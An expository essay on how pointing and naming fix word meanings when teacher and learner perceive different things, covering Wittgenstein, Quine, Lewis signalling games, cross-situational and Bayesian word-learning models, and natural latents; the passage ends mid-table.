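# How pointing and naming give a word a shared meaning when teacher and learner see different things

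## What pointing and naming leave open

Ostension is showing what a word means by directing someone's attention to an instance, usually by pointing or looking, while saying the word. Parents do this with small children, and travellers and their hosts do it when they share no language. Philosophers have long disagreed over how much someone can learn from it. The problem is harder when teacher and learner perceive different things.

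A blue mug and a blue ball stand on a table. A white mug stands behind a yellow cereal box, where the teacher can see it and the learner cannot. The teacher points at the blue mug and says "dax". A moment later the teacher mentions "the other dax".

After the pointing, "dax" might mean mug, blue, or thing, or it might be this mug's own name. Each is a candidate meaning, one that fits everything the learner has perceived so far. "The other dax" implies that there are exactly two daxes. The learner can see only one mug, and a proper name would apply to only one thing, so the learner rules out both of those meanings. Counting the box, there are three things in view, so the learner also rules out "thing". Two of the things are blue, so the learner concludes that "dax" means blue, although the teacher meant mug.

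Without the box, the learner sees that "mug" is true of two objects and so is "blue", and cannot tell which of them the teacher has in mind. With the box in place, the learner is confident and wrong, and could not correct the mistake by thinking harder, because the only mug that would keep the right answer possible is hidden.

Even when nothing is hidden, pointing leaves several things open. One is the referent, the object the speaker is talking about on this occasion. In *Reference as an Interactive Achievement*, a study of two German mothers and their children, Heller and Rohlfing (2017) observe that a pointing gesture only roughly indicates an area, which may hold several things. Once the learner has found the object, it is still unclear whether the speaker means its kind, colour, material or location. And if "dax" does have to do with mugs, it is still open whether the word also applies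 to teacups or tankards. A word's meaning is the rule that determines what the word applies to in every case, including things that neither teacher nor learner has seen.

In *Using an Egocentric Human Simulation Paradigm to quantify referential and semantic ambiguity*, Caplan, Peng and colleagues (2023) call uncertainty about which object the speaker means referential ambiguity, and any remaining uncertainty about the word's meaning semantic ambiguity. In their example, a child may know that the speaker means the dog and not the dishwasher, but still not know whether the word is the dog's name or means "pet", "poodle", "animal" or "spotted".

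### Augustine, Wittgenstein and Quine

Augustine of Hippo gave the classic account of naming in his *Confessions*, around the year 400. He recalls learning words without lessons. When his elders named an object and turned towards it, he grasped that the sound was their name for it. He understood what they meant from their faces, eyes, gestures and tone of voice, which he regards as a sort of natural language common to all peoples. He also heard the words repeatedly in their places in sentences, so his account includes repetition as well as pointing. It explains much less about how a learner knows which aspect of an object the speaker means. A speaker can gesture and look towards the mug in the same way whether they mean the mug or its colour.

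Wittgenstein (1953) opens *Philosophical Investigations* by quoting this passage, and finds in it a general picture of language in which words name objects, sentences combine names, and the meaning of a word is the object it stands for. He allows that the picture fits some languages, such as one made up only of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam", which a builder calls out to an assistant who fetches the stones. He denies that it fits everything people call language.

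Wittgenstein argues that an ostensive definition, one given by pointing, "can be variously interpreted in every case". If someone points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'", the hearer may think "two" is the name of that particular group of nuts. Or, if the speaker means to name the group, the hearer may take the name for a numeral. The speaker can prevent the first mistake by saying "This *number* is called 'two'", but that helps only a hearer who already has the word "number", or at least understands the place in language that the word marks. Similarly, in his chess example, "This is the king" tells a pupil how to use the piece only if the pupil already knows the game, or knows what a piece in a game is. He therefore says that Augustine describes the child as if it had come into a strange country already able to speak a language, but not the one spoken there.

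Wittgenstein also considers the objection that the learner need only guess whether the teacher is pointing to the shape or the colour. He asks what pointing to one rather than the other consists in. People sometimes cover the outline with a hand to attend to the colour, or screw up their eyes to attend to the shape, but they don't always do something like this, and a hearer who had all the same sensations as the speaker could still understand the definition differently. The circumstances before and after the pointing decide what the speaker pointed to, and the learner's later use of the word shows how the learner understood it. In the mug scene, nobody would notice the misunderstanding while people asked only for the blue mug, but it would come out when somebody asked for a dax and got the ball.

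Wittgenstein accepts that pointing can define a word, and he calls the definition of "two" by pointing at nuts perfectly exact. But he denies that such definitions can come first. As Speaks (2007) puts it in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, naming presupposes too much ability with language to be the foundation of that ability.

The experiment by Caplan and colleagues gives some idea of how much it helps a learner to already have a place for a word. They showed 71 adults silent five-second clips from cameras that infants had worn on their heads during play, with a beep where the parent had named a toy. The adults picked the toy they thought the parent meant and then guessed the word. They gave the exact word on 34% of all trials, but on 78% of the trials where they had picked the right toy. The researchers conclude that finding the referent is the main bottleneck in early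 word learning. That seems too quick, because these adults already had the words "rabbit" and "hammer" and knew how English speakers talk about toys. They resemble Wittgenstein's travellers, who already have a language when they arrive in a strange country, but they had the further advantage of knowing the language the parents spoke.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a field linguist working on a wholly unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit scurries by, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist notes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. The linguist can test it by asking "Gavagai?" in front of other things and seeing whether the speaker assents or dissents. If the speaker dissents in front of a white goat, for example, the linguist can rule out both "white" and "animal" as translations.

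Quine's argument concerns rival meanings that no such test can separate. "Gavagai" might apply to rabbits, brief temporal stages of rabbits, or undetached rabbit parts, or it might name rabbithood or the single scattered mass of all rabbits. Whenever one of these is present, so are the rest, so a native speaker would assent on the same occasions whichever one the word meant. More pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but he would first have to translate "same", and Quine holds that he can adjust that translation to suit any of the readings. Quine therefore distinguishes the one-word sentence "Gavagai", which observation can match with "Rabbit", from the term "gavagai", whose reference observation cannot fix. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, states Quine's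 conclusion that there is no fact of the matter about how reference divides up. This goes well beyond Wittgenstein because it is a claim about what there is to know, so even unlimited time would not help a learner. Whether two minds can still be expected to arrive at the same concepts is a separate question, which has formal answers.

### A game with two perfect solutions

David Lewis meant his theory of convention as a reply to Quine's scepticism about meaning, according to the *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*. *Convention* (1969, excerpted in 2016) treats language use as a coordination problem, a situation in which each party does well only if their choices match, and more than one match would work. The usual example is choosing whether to drive on the left or the right.

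His model is a game between a sender and a receiver. On each round, either the mug or the ball is needed, with equal odds. The sender sees which one is needed and can say "dax" or "wug". The receiver hears the word, sees nothing else, and hands over the mug or the ball. Both score 1 if it is the right object and 0 otherwise. Neither word means anything beforehand. The sender and receiver each have four possible strategies, and each cell of the table gives each player's average score.

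| Sender's strategy | "dax": give mug; "wug": give ball | "dax": give ball; "wug": give mug | Always give mug | Always give ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug: "dax"; ball: "wug" | **1** | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Mug: "wug"; ball: "dax" | 0 | **1** | ½ | ½ |
| Always "dax" | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always "wug" | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Two of the equilibria are perfect, the cells that hold a 1, and Lewis calls these signalling systems. A player who alone departs from either one drops to ½ or 0. There is no reason to prefer one system over the other, because swapping the words "dax" and "wug" throughout turns each into the other and leaves every score unchanged. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, concludes that the meaning of the signals is "purely conventional". "Dax"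 means mug between these two players only because they have settled into using it that way.

The sender and receiver might also settle on strategies that convey no information. If the sender always says the same word and the receiver always hands over the same object, both average ½ and neither can do better by changing alone. The table has four such equilibria. Skyrms reports that in a simple model of evolution, almost every starting population escapes them when there are two equally likely states, but some get stuck when there are three states or the odds are uneven. People seem to have similar trouble. In the experiments in *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups quickly developed conventions in the basic game, but clear meanings were less common with more states or unequal odds.

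The model does not fully answer Quine, because it assumes that sender and receiver divide the world into the same states and acts, which Quine's linguist cannot assume. The review of Skyrms' book makes the related complaint that Lewis presupposes rational agents who already have thoughts about things.

A teacher has learned the convention from other people and will not renegotiate it, so the sender's strategy is now fixed, say to the top row of the table, and only one reply earns 1. The possible conventions are no longer equally good for the learner, who has to find out which one the teacher uses rather than agree on one. The convention is still arbitrary, but the learner can be wrong about it.

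The learner may also get less useful feedback than the receiver in Lewis's game, where every round ends with a score. A learner who only overhears "dax" gets no score, and one who acts on the word may succeed despite having the wrong meaning.

### Four ways to perceive less

Lewis's receiver cannot see the state of the world but knows which states are possible. The learner with the mug does not know even that, because the learner is unaware of one of the items on the table. This is partial perception, which means perceiving only some of what one's partner perceives. It comes in at least four kinds that call for different remedies.

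In the white mug example, a box blocks the view, and moving the box or the learner solves the problem. A difference in what two people saw earlier can have the same effect as the box. Quine imagines a native who assents to "Gavagai?" after seeing only a movement in the grass, because he saw rabbits near the spot earlier and the linguist did not.

A missing sense is harder to repair. A blind learner can feel the blue mug's handle and weight and learn a good deal about mugs, but can't discover by touch that it matches the ball in colour. In the third kind, attention, the learner can see the whole scene but is looking at the ball when the teacher says "dax", and a tap on the table may be enough to redirect their attention.

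The last kind is a missing distinction. A learner may look straight at indigo cloth and see it as just another blue thing. Quine also gives the example of a local "rabbit-fly", which natives recognise from some way off by its long wings and erratic flight. When they glimpse an animal badly but see the fly near it, they know the animal is a rabbit. The same light reaches the linguist's eyes, but he doesn't know that the fly signals a rabbit. Of the four kinds, this is probably the hardest to notice, since both parties are looking at the same thing and have no obvious reason to suspect a difference.

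Senders who each see only part of a situation can still communicate successfully. Skyrms describes a game with four states and two senders, neither of whom can identify the state alone. Suppose the states are a blue mug, a blue ball, a white mug and a white ball. One sender sees only colour, the other sees only shape, and each has two signals. The receiver must use both signals to pick out the object. The players can evolve a perfect signalling system, though they may not. Such a system is possible because the two views complement each other and all three players do well only when the receiver chooses correctly.

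Teacher and learner do share joint attention, which means that they attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does. Heller and Rohlfing say it begins at about nine months of age. They stress that locating the target of a point and working out what the speaker means by it are separate achievements. The mug scene supports this, because the learner gets the word wrong even though joint attention to the blue mug is complete.

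That exchange went wrong because the teacher spoke as if the white mug were in their common ground, along with the blue mug and the ball, when it was not. Common ground is what both parties take each other to know or see, as opposed to what each merely happens to know or see. The idea is demanding because it seems to require that each knows what the other knows, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall called this difficulty the mutual knowledge paradox. People usually manage to communicate in everyday life despite it.

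### The pair as the unit of study

In *A communicative approach to early word learning*, Yurovsky (2018) argues that researchers have misdescribed the task of learning words. They usually describe a lone child who must work out what words mean by observing words, objects and cues such as gaze. Experiments show that infants can do this, but not well. In one early study, only 30% of infants aged two to four months followed an adult's gaze on even one of two trials, and adults also struggle in complicated scenes. Yet children learn thousands of words in a few years. Yurovsky proposes treating communication as the goal and vocabulary as a tool for it. On this view, researchers should study the parent and child together, because what the child hears depends on the child.

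The first of his two arguments is about coordination. The right name for a thing is whatever other people call it, whereas the best way to walk does not depend on what other people do. A bias that would mislead a learner elsewhere therefore does no harm in naming, as long as everybody has it. People think that "gavagai" means rabbit because they would have wanted to talk about a rabbit, and this cuts an endless list of candidates down to a few. This is a sensible account of how learners converge in practice, but Quine could accept all of it and reply that a shared habit of guessing "rabbit" does not make "rabbit stage" false.

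The other argument is that parents fit their speech to the child. The child's gaze predicts what the parent is talking about better than the parent's own gaze does, so a child who assumed that every new word named what they were already looking at would be right more often than not. Parents need not intend to teach. They tend to correct a child who calls a dog a horse, because that mistake disrupts the conversation, but let grammatical errors pass.

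Yurovsky draws an analogy with finding out whether a given number is in a list of a thousand. If the list is in no order, the search may take a thousand looks. If a helper who knows where the searcher will look first has arranged the list accordingly, one look is enough, as in ideal teaching. If the list is in ascending order, the searcher can start in the middle and discard half of what remains each time, so about ten looks are enough. Speech meant to be understood is like the list in ascending order. The analogy explains how speech could greatly help learners without anyone having designed it for them, but it does not measure how much real speech helps.

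Both arguments depend on what teacher and learner have in common. Biases don't lead the two to different meanings when they are shared, but a blind child and a sighted parent will not find all the same things striking. Parents can fit their words to the child's view only as far as they keep track of it. A teacher who had noticed what the cereal box was hiding would have moved it before mentioning the other dax.

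## How repeated and well-chosen examples narrow a meaning

The learner in the mug scene had one pointing and one remark. Most learners hear a word many times, in different situations. If the mug stands beside a teapot on Monday and a newspaper on Tuesday, a learner who hears "dax" on both days can rule out "teapot" and "newspaper" as meanings. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning, which means finding a word's meaning from what recurs across the situations where the learner hears it.

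The strictest version is elimination, in which the learner keeps a list of everything the word could mean and at each naming strikes off whatever is absent. Suppose there are 100 wrong candidates, each present at any given naming with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. On average, 10 remain after one naming, 1 after two and 0.1 after three. The chance that all the wrong candidates are gone is almost zero after one naming, 37% after two, 90% after three and 99% after four.

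Narrowing a word's meaning takes much longer when another object is nearly always present with the one being named. If a saucer is under the mug at 90% of namings, the learner needs 44 namings to have a 99% chance of seeing the mug without the saucer at least once.

### An endless list of candidates

Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, found mathematically that a learner faced with infinitely many possible meanings doesn't always need strong constraints to rule most of them out. Quine's gavagai example has led many psychologists to claim that word learning is a choice of this kind and is impossible without such constraints. Blythe and colleagues doubt that Quine made this claim. He never says that the number of possible meanings is infinite, and they read him as worried about meanings that always apply together.

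Their ideal learner infers a set of possible meanings at each naming and keeps those that have turned up in every set so far. They assume that the true meaning is always in the set, and that every wrong meaning has some chance of staying out of it. Number the wrong meanings 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let pₘ(t) be the probability that number m is still in the running after t namings, given that all the earlier numbers have dropped out. The probability that the learner has the word after t namings is then

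L(t) = [1 − p₁(t)] × [1 − p₂(t)] × [1 − p₃(t)] × …

The learner can get arbitrarily close to certainty in a finite number of namings if and only if the sum p₁(t) + p₂(t) + p₃(t) + … shrinks to zero as t grows. The two assumptions guarantee this for a finite list, but for an infinite one the probabilities must also decrease fast enough further down the list.

The probabilities can fall very slowly. Suppose wrong meaning number m comes to the learner's mind with probability 0.5/√m, which is 50% for the first, 5% for the hundredth and 0.5% for the ten-thousandth. These probabilities add up to infinity, so infinitely many wrong meanings occur to the learner at every naming, and infinitely many survive the first two. Yet the expected number of survivors is only 0.33 after three namings and 0.10 after four. Blythe and colleagues show that dividing by any positive power of m, however small, also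 works. If the probabilities fall still more slowly, in proportion to one over the logarithm of m, the guarantee fails, but in their example the failure would show only with more than 10¹⁸ candidates.

They also ran simulations with an extremely weak ranking and up to 16.8 million wrong meanings. The time the slowest learners needed depended on the most persistent wrong meaning, not on how many there were. If that meaning comes up at a fraction c of the namings, the learner needs about ln ε / ln c namings to bring the chance of failure down to ε. For c = 0.99 and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 460. Namings that come close together help less, because many of the same things are present each time, as when a word is used ten times at one breakfast.

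Elimination here means that a candidate meaning fails to come to the learner's mind, whether or not anything in the world counts against it. A learner who thought of "undetached rabbit parts" at the first naming but not at the second has dropped it because of how they rank meanings by plausibility, not because of evidence. Blythe and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that elimination cannot separate meanings that always come to mind together. They suggest that Quine's odd candidates might still drop out without extra learning, because anyone who thinks of rabbit parts also thinks of "rabbit", so eliminating "rabbit" eliminates rabbit parts too. This works if the word means "white". If the word means "rabbit", then "rabbit" is never eliminated, and rabbit parts can remain a candidate indefinitely.

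### When the learner misses the referent

Partial perception breaks the assumption that the true meaning is always among those inferred. Suppose the learner, through inattention or a blocked view, misses the referent at 30% of the namings. A strict eliminator then keeps the true meaning through three namings with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34, and through ten with probability 0.03. In the example with 100 wrong candidates, three namings would leave the list empty about 59% of the time, and the learner would then have to conclude that the word means nothing.

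A learner can solve this by keeping a tally for each candidate and picking the highest. After 20 namings, the learner will have seen the mug about 14 times and each ordinary rival about twice. In the long run, the mug will have the highest tally unless the learner sees some companion object at more than 70% of the namings. For example, a parent's hand might sometimes cover the mug while the saucer stays in plain view, so that over 100 namings the learner sees the mug 70 times and the saucer 80 times. The learner then decides that the word means saucer, and more namings at these rates strengthen the mistake.

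Comparing situations with and without the word would help the learner rule out the saucer if it is always on the table, since the learner would also see it when nobody mentions mugs, but it would not help much if saucers appear only with mugs.

Blythe and colleagues simulated learning under the relaxed assumption. Their learner holds one guess at a time and, when the current situation doesn't contain it, switches to whichever meaning in view has come up most often with the word. Learning was slower but still worked when the true meaning came up at fewer than half the namings. However, they always made the true meaning likelier to come up than any rival, so the simulation shows how missing the referent affects learning but doesn't test the saucer case.

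They expect real words to meet this condition because languages adapt to learners, so a word whose meaning learners could not infer would end up changing its meaning. This is a fair argument about learners who resemble the rest of the community, but it does not show that someone who perceives the world differently from the people whose guesses shaped the language could infer the same meanings.

The physicists Tilles and Fontanari (2012), in *Critical behavior in a cross-situational lexicon learning scenario*, worked out how much error a counting learner can stand. In their model there are N objects, each with its own word. At each trial the learner hears a word and sees C objects. The right object is normally among them, but with probability γ the trial is corrupt and shows only wrong ones. They think such trials usually come from a learner who has narrowed the scene too far. The learner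 eventually gets the word if γ is below

γ꜀ = 1 − C/N

and fails above it. The reasoning is short. The learner sees the right object at a fraction 1 − γ of the trials. The wrong objects share the remaining places equally, which gives each of them a rate of (C − 1 + γ)/(N − 1). The two rates are equal when 1 − γ = C/N.

With ten objects and two in view at a time, the critical noise level is 80%. A learner who misses the referent at 70% of the namings still succeeds, because they see it at 30% of them and each wrong object at only 19%. By the formula that Tilles and Fontanari fitted to their simulations, the chance of error is about 15% after 100 namings and below 0.1% after 400. Learning takes much longer close to the critical level, because the range of noise levels where the outcome is uncertain shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials.

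The saucer example and the critical level both follow from the rule that the learner must see the right object more often than any single rival. The physicists' learner tolerates so much error because the errors are spread evenly over nine other objects, but a single object that consistently appears with the right one can do more harm than frequent random inattention.

At exactly 80% noise, the learner sees random pairs from the ten objects, so the namings carry no information and no method would do better than counting. The learner may still hold the right answer for long stretches by luck, and anyone who tested the learner during one of them would conclude that the word was learned. Above 80%, the tally nearly always points to a wrong object, but this is a fault of the counting method. The right object is now the one that appears least, so a learner who knew the noise level could pick it.

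### Meanings that no number of examples can separate

The general limit is simple to state. No number of examples can separate two meanings that give the learner the same distribution of observations. By Bayes' rule, the odds between meanings A and B after some observations are

odds after = odds before × P(observations | A) / P(observations | B)

If the two probabilities are equal for every possible set of observations, the last factor is always 1, so the learner's odds stay the same even after a million examples.

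Suppose a merchant has equal amounts of indigo and navy cloth, and a learner sees both as plain blue. The merchant goes through the bolts in random order and says whether each one is dax. Whether "dax" means indigo or navy, the learner sees blue cloth every time and hears it called dax half the time. The learner can infer that "dax" doesn't mean blue, since half the blue cloth isn't dax, and can reasonably suspect a difference they cannot see. But they cannot learn which of the two colors the word means, however many bolts the merchant labels.

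The limit concerns what the learner observes, so partial perception adds to Quine's problem. "Rabbit" and "rabbit stage" produce the same observations for everybody, while "indigo" and "navy" do so only for people who cannot see the difference. The learner needs a new kind of observation, such as a label on the bolt of cloth or help from a friend with better colour vision, rather than more of the same kind. A learner may also start out favouring the right meaning, as people do for "rabbit", and will then be right without any help from the examples. The same limit applies to an AI system that learns a goal from human judgements.

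### Three poodles called "fep"

So far the teacher has named things as they happened to appear. A teacher who chooses which examples to show gives the learner more information, because the choice is itself evidence of what the word means.

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, built a model of a learner who uses this evidence. The learner starts with a probability for each candidate meaning, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of getting these examples if that meaning were the true one. They assume that the teacher draws examples at random from the things the word applies to. If a meaning covers a certain number of things (its size), the likelihood of n examples that all fit it is

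P(examples | meaning) = (1 / size)ⁿ

and it is zero if any example fails to fit. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Smaller meanings make the same examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose a town has 50 dogs, 5 of them poodles. A teacher points to three poodles in turn and calls each one a fep. If "fep" means poodle, the likelihood of these examples is (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. If it means dog, the likelihood is (1/50)³, or 1 in 125,000. The ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of poodle, because three dogs drawn at random are very unlikely to all be poodles.

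A learner who only rules out meanings that don't fit learns nothing from the second and third poodles, because every meaning that fits one poodle fits all three. Counting how often each meaning fits doesn't help either, since "dog" and "poodle" have both fit every time. The next table shows what happens if the learner starts out thinking "dog" is 100 times as plausible as "poodle", as people might if they expect a new word to name a familiar, middle-sized category.

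| Poodles called "fep" | Likelihood ratio, poodle to dog | Odds after the examples | Chance that a beagle is a fep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 for dog | 91% |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | even | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 for poodle | 9% |

People behave roughly as the model predicts. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles and had them help a puppet who spoke another language. After seeing one example of a new word, such as a Dalmatian, the students extended the word to 76% of the other items in the same everyday category, such as other dogs. After three Dalmatians, or three equally similar vegetables or vehicles, the figure fell to 16%. After three dogs of different breeds, it was 91%, and after three different kinds of animal, the students also included most of the other animals. Xu and Tenenbaum also found that four-year-olds narrowed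 a word's meaning when three similar objects were each named once, but not when one object was named three times. The model predicts this difference because naming the same object again doesn't add an independent example.

The prior is essential because the size principle alone would favour the smallest meaning that fits, "these three dogs and no others". Its likelihood is (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, more than four times that of "poodle". A learner who thought every possible collection of things equally plausible would therefore never extend a word to anything new. A teacher who can give other kinds of evidence can do better than showing more poodles. Saying that a beagle is not a fep reduces the likelihood of "dog" to zero at once.

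### What the teacher could reach

The ratio of 1,000 to 1 depends on the learner's belief that the teacher could have pointed to any of the 50 dogs. Suppose the teacher is in a pen with the five poodles and cannot reach the other dogs, and the learner knows this. The teacher then picks from the same five animals whether "fep" means poodle or dog. The likelihood is (1/5)³ under both meanings, so the ratio is 1 and the three poodles do not help the learner choose between them.

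Adults and preschool children take into account how examples were chosen. In an experiment that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, a teacher either chose all three examples, or chose the first and then offered the child a sticker for finding two more. To be safe, children who wanted the sticker picked objects that closely resembled the first. They ended up with essentially the same three examples as the other group, but extended the word to a wider range of objects. They rightly did not treat their own cautious choices as evidence that the word had a narrow meaning.

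A learner can only make this allowance if he or she knows what the teacher could reach. A learner who cannot see the fence around the pen will reason perfectly well from the wrong premise, and give 1,000 to 1 for "poodle" when the teacher meant "dog". Doubt about the fence has a large effect too. If the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the teacher could reach only poodles, whatever the word means, the ratio is

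1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 10

The other 90% hardly matters, because if "dog" means all dogs, the teacher is very unlikely to name three poodles unless the fence leaves only poodles to point at. Naming more poodles doesn't help, because the fence would explain those too, so the ratio can never rise above 10 to 1. The learner would learn more by looking in the pen once than by hearing another hundred poodles named.

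### Teachers who choose for a particular learner

Good teachers don't pick examples at random. If "fep" means dog, a sensible teacher avoids showing three poodles, knowing what the learner would make of them. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths modelled this under the name of pedagogical sampling. Their two equations define teacher and learner in terms of each other:

P(teacher shows example | meaning) ∝ P(learner infers meaning | example)^α

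P(learner infers meaning | example) ∝ P(teacher shows example | meaning) × P(meaning)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", with each set of probabilities scaled to add up to 1. The number α measures how strongly the teacher prefers more helpful examples. The solution is a pair of strategies that satisfies both equations, and one can look for it by alternating between the equations.

A small example shows how much a learner gains by expecting the teacher to choose helpful examples. Suppose there are only two dogs, a poodle and a beagle, "fep" is equally likely to mean "poodle" or "dog", the teacher shows one animal, and α is 1. On seeing the poodle, a learner who only checks which meanings fit gives "poodle" a probability of 1/2, and one who assumes the animal was drawn at random gives it 2/3. A teacher who means "dog" and expects the first kind of learner shows the beagle two times out of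 three, because it would leave that learner in no doubt. A learner who expects such a teacher therefore gives "poodle" 3/4 on seeing the poodle. If the teacher anticipates this learner's reasoning, and the learner takes that into account, the probability rises to 5/6. Another round raises it to 7/8, and further rounds bring it closer to 1, so a perfectly cooperative pair needs only a single poodle.

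The speed comes from what the teacher and learner assume about each other's view. The teacher has to know what the learner would conclude from each example, which depends on the meanings the learner considers and what the learner can perceive. Showing a beagle doesn't help a learner who can't tell it from a poodle. The learner has to know which examples the teacher could choose from, and the more the learner infers from the choice, the more a mistake about the options will mislead them. If the beagle was at the vet, the teacher would have shown the poodle whatever "fep" meant, so the learner's near-certainty is unfounded.

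The rational speech act model of Michael Frank and Noah Goodman applies the same back-and-forth reasoning to words. It starts with an imaginary listener, L₀, who takes words literally. A speaker, S, chooses words with L₀ in mind, and the actual listener, L₁, interprets the words with S in mind:

L₀(object | word) ∝ P(object) if the word is true of the object, and 0 otherwise

S(word | object) ∝ L₀(object | word)^α

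L₁(object | word) ∝ S(word | object) × P(object)

Many versions also lower the probability of long or awkward words. As in pedagogical sampling, α measures how strongly the speaker prefers the more informative option.

Suppose the teacher says "mug" at the earlier table with the blue mug, the blue ball and the white mug. Everyone knows the words "blue", "white", "mug" and "ball", α is 1, and each object is equally likely to be the one meant. A speaker who meant the white mug could have said "white", which fits nothing else on the table, and so would say "mug" one time in three. No word fits the blue mug alone, so a speaker who meant it would say "mug" half the time. L₁ therefore gives the blue mug 3/5 and the white mug 2/5. But a learner whose view of the white mug is blocked by the cereal box sees just one mug, gives it a probability of 1, and will be wrong in two cases out of five.

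The model also applies to new words. Suppose the teacher uses "dax" to pick out the blue mug, "dax" means either "mug" or "blue", and the teacher has another word for the other property. An informative speaker prefers the word for the property that fits fewer objects. With everything in view, there are two mugs and two blue things, so the learner has no reason to favour either meaning. From behind the box, the learner sees only one mug but two blue things, and so favours "mug" by two to one. "Mug" is the right meaning, but the learner favours it only because the box hides the other mug. If the box had hidden the blue ball instead, the learner would have favoured "blue" by two to one.

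All three equations use the same set of objects, which is assumed to be common ground. The listener needs to know which objects the speaker had in mind as alternatives and which other words the speaker could have used. The speaker needs to know what the listener can see. Without this knowledge, either party can average over the possibilities, as the learner did with the fence, but their conclusions will be weaker.

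### Concepts that have to come first

These models assume that the learner can at least entertain the right meaning. Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, drops that assumption. The learner in this model starts with some concepts and with rules that specify which concepts unlock which others. Each lesson aims at one concept, which the learner acquires if they already have its prerequisites. Otherwise they receive a blank, which is the same for every lesson that is out of reach, so rephrasing the lesson doesn't help.

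Taşkesen's worked example uses abstract symbols, but it fits Wittgenstein's chess pupil, who doesn't yet know what a piece in a game is, well. The teacher wants to teach one of four pieces, and the pupil has no idea which, so the pupil's uncertainty is 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. If the teacher begins with "This is the king", the lesson conveys nothing, because the pupil gets a blank and would have got the same blank for the queen, the rook or the bishop. If the teacher first explains what a piece is, the pupil still doesn't know which of the four is coming but can now understand any of them, and the second lesson conveys all 2 bits. Before the first lesson, the pupil could distinguish only two outcomes, the lesson on pieces and a blank, which allows at most 1 bit per lesson. Afterwards the pupil can distinguish five different lessons, which allows up to 2.3 bits.

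Taşkesen proves a lower limit on the average number of lessons:

average lessons ≥ the larger of (average number of steps to the target) and (uncertainty about the target ÷ the most information one lesson can carry)

In the chess case the two terms are 2 and about 0.9 (2/2.3), so any teacher would need at least two lessons. In the basic model, the number of steps usually determines how many lessons are needed, because once the learner can reach the target, one more lesson is enough to identify it. This produces sharp thresholds. If a known target takes five steps, five lessons are enough but four achieve nothing. A school with ten such pupils and 40 lessons could teach the concept to eight pupils by giving them five lessons each, but none would learn it if all ten got four lessons each.

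When learners differ, a shared series of lessons can be much longer than the series each would need alone. Taşkesen constructs cases in which each of k learners could reach the same concept in L lessons of their own, but a shared series needs k(L − 1) + 1. Four learners who each need five lessons alone would need 17 together. These are worst cases, designed so that no learner's intermediate steps help the others. In most classes, learners probably have more of these steps in common.

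The model also leaves out memory. A pupil who writes down a sentence that makes no sense yet may understand it later, and Taşkesen acknowledges that this would shorten the teaching. A more serious limitation for pointing and naming is that the model's learner always notices when a lesson has failed, because a failed lesson conveys nothing to him. Wittgenstein's hearer took "two" for the name of a pair of nuts, so he did get a meaning from the lesson, and neither he nor the teacher had any reason to think that a lesson was missing.

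## When two minds can be expected to have the same concepts

In the models of learning from examples, the learner starts with a list of candidate meanings that is assumed to include the teacher's. The models don't explain where the list comes from, or why two people's lists should be alike. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Natural Latents* that learners must build most of this list before the teacher speaks. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which carry little information, so they must already have found nearly all the things that a word could name.

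Suppose a teacher uses the word "dax" for some pictures made of 20 squares, each black or white. There are 1,048,576 such pictures, and every way of sorting them into daxes and non-daxes is a possible meaning of the word. Each picture the teacher labels rules out half of the remaining meanings. A learner who treated all the meanings as equally likely would therefore need a label for every picture.

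One reply is that the list can be very long if teacher and learner rank its entries similarly. Two friends who agree to meet in Paris but forget to say where have thousands of places to choose from, and both may well go to the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, if "mug" has a prior probability of 1/8, three bits of information are enough to single it out, even if infinitely many odd alternatives share the other 7/8. This seems right, and it fits what Blythe and colleagues found about infinite lists. But explaining why two people should rank the candidates alike is much the same puzzle.

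Similar brains may be enough to explain why a mother and her child have the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell want an explanation that also covers people from different cultures, scientists before and after a change of theory, and humans and AI systems. They accept Quine's point that two models can make the same predictions with very different internal structures. But people do communicate successfully with language, and separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. So Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee that two minds' concepts match.

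### Two sides of a teapot

Suppose a teapot or a kettle, with equal probability, stands on a table between a teacher and a learner, who each see one side of it. Anyone can tell which object it is from either side. Each side also has a 10% chance of being scratched, whichever object it is and whether or not the other side is scratched. X₁ is the appearance of the teacher's side, and X₂ is the appearance of the learner's side.

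A latent variable is an unobserved quantity, such as the kind of object, included in a model to explain what someone observes. Teacher and learner may use different latent variables, T for the teacher and L for the learner, to explain why the two sides are correlated. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions about T and L.

The first is agreement on the observables, which means that teacher and learner give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. They may have learned how the sides go together by walking round many teapots and kettles, so they don't have to see both sides now.

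The second is mediation, which means that T accounts for all the dependence between the two sides:

P(X₁, X₂ | T) = P(X₁ | T) × P(X₂ | T)

Someone who knows T learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. The same must be true of L.

Under these assumptions, the teacher can be sure that T is a function of L, whatever L happens to be, if and only if T also meets a condition called redundancy:

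T = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Either side alone is enough to work out T. A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. In the teapot case, only the kind of object is a natural latent.

| What T might be | Accounts for the dependence between the sides? | Recoverable from either side? |
|---|---|---|
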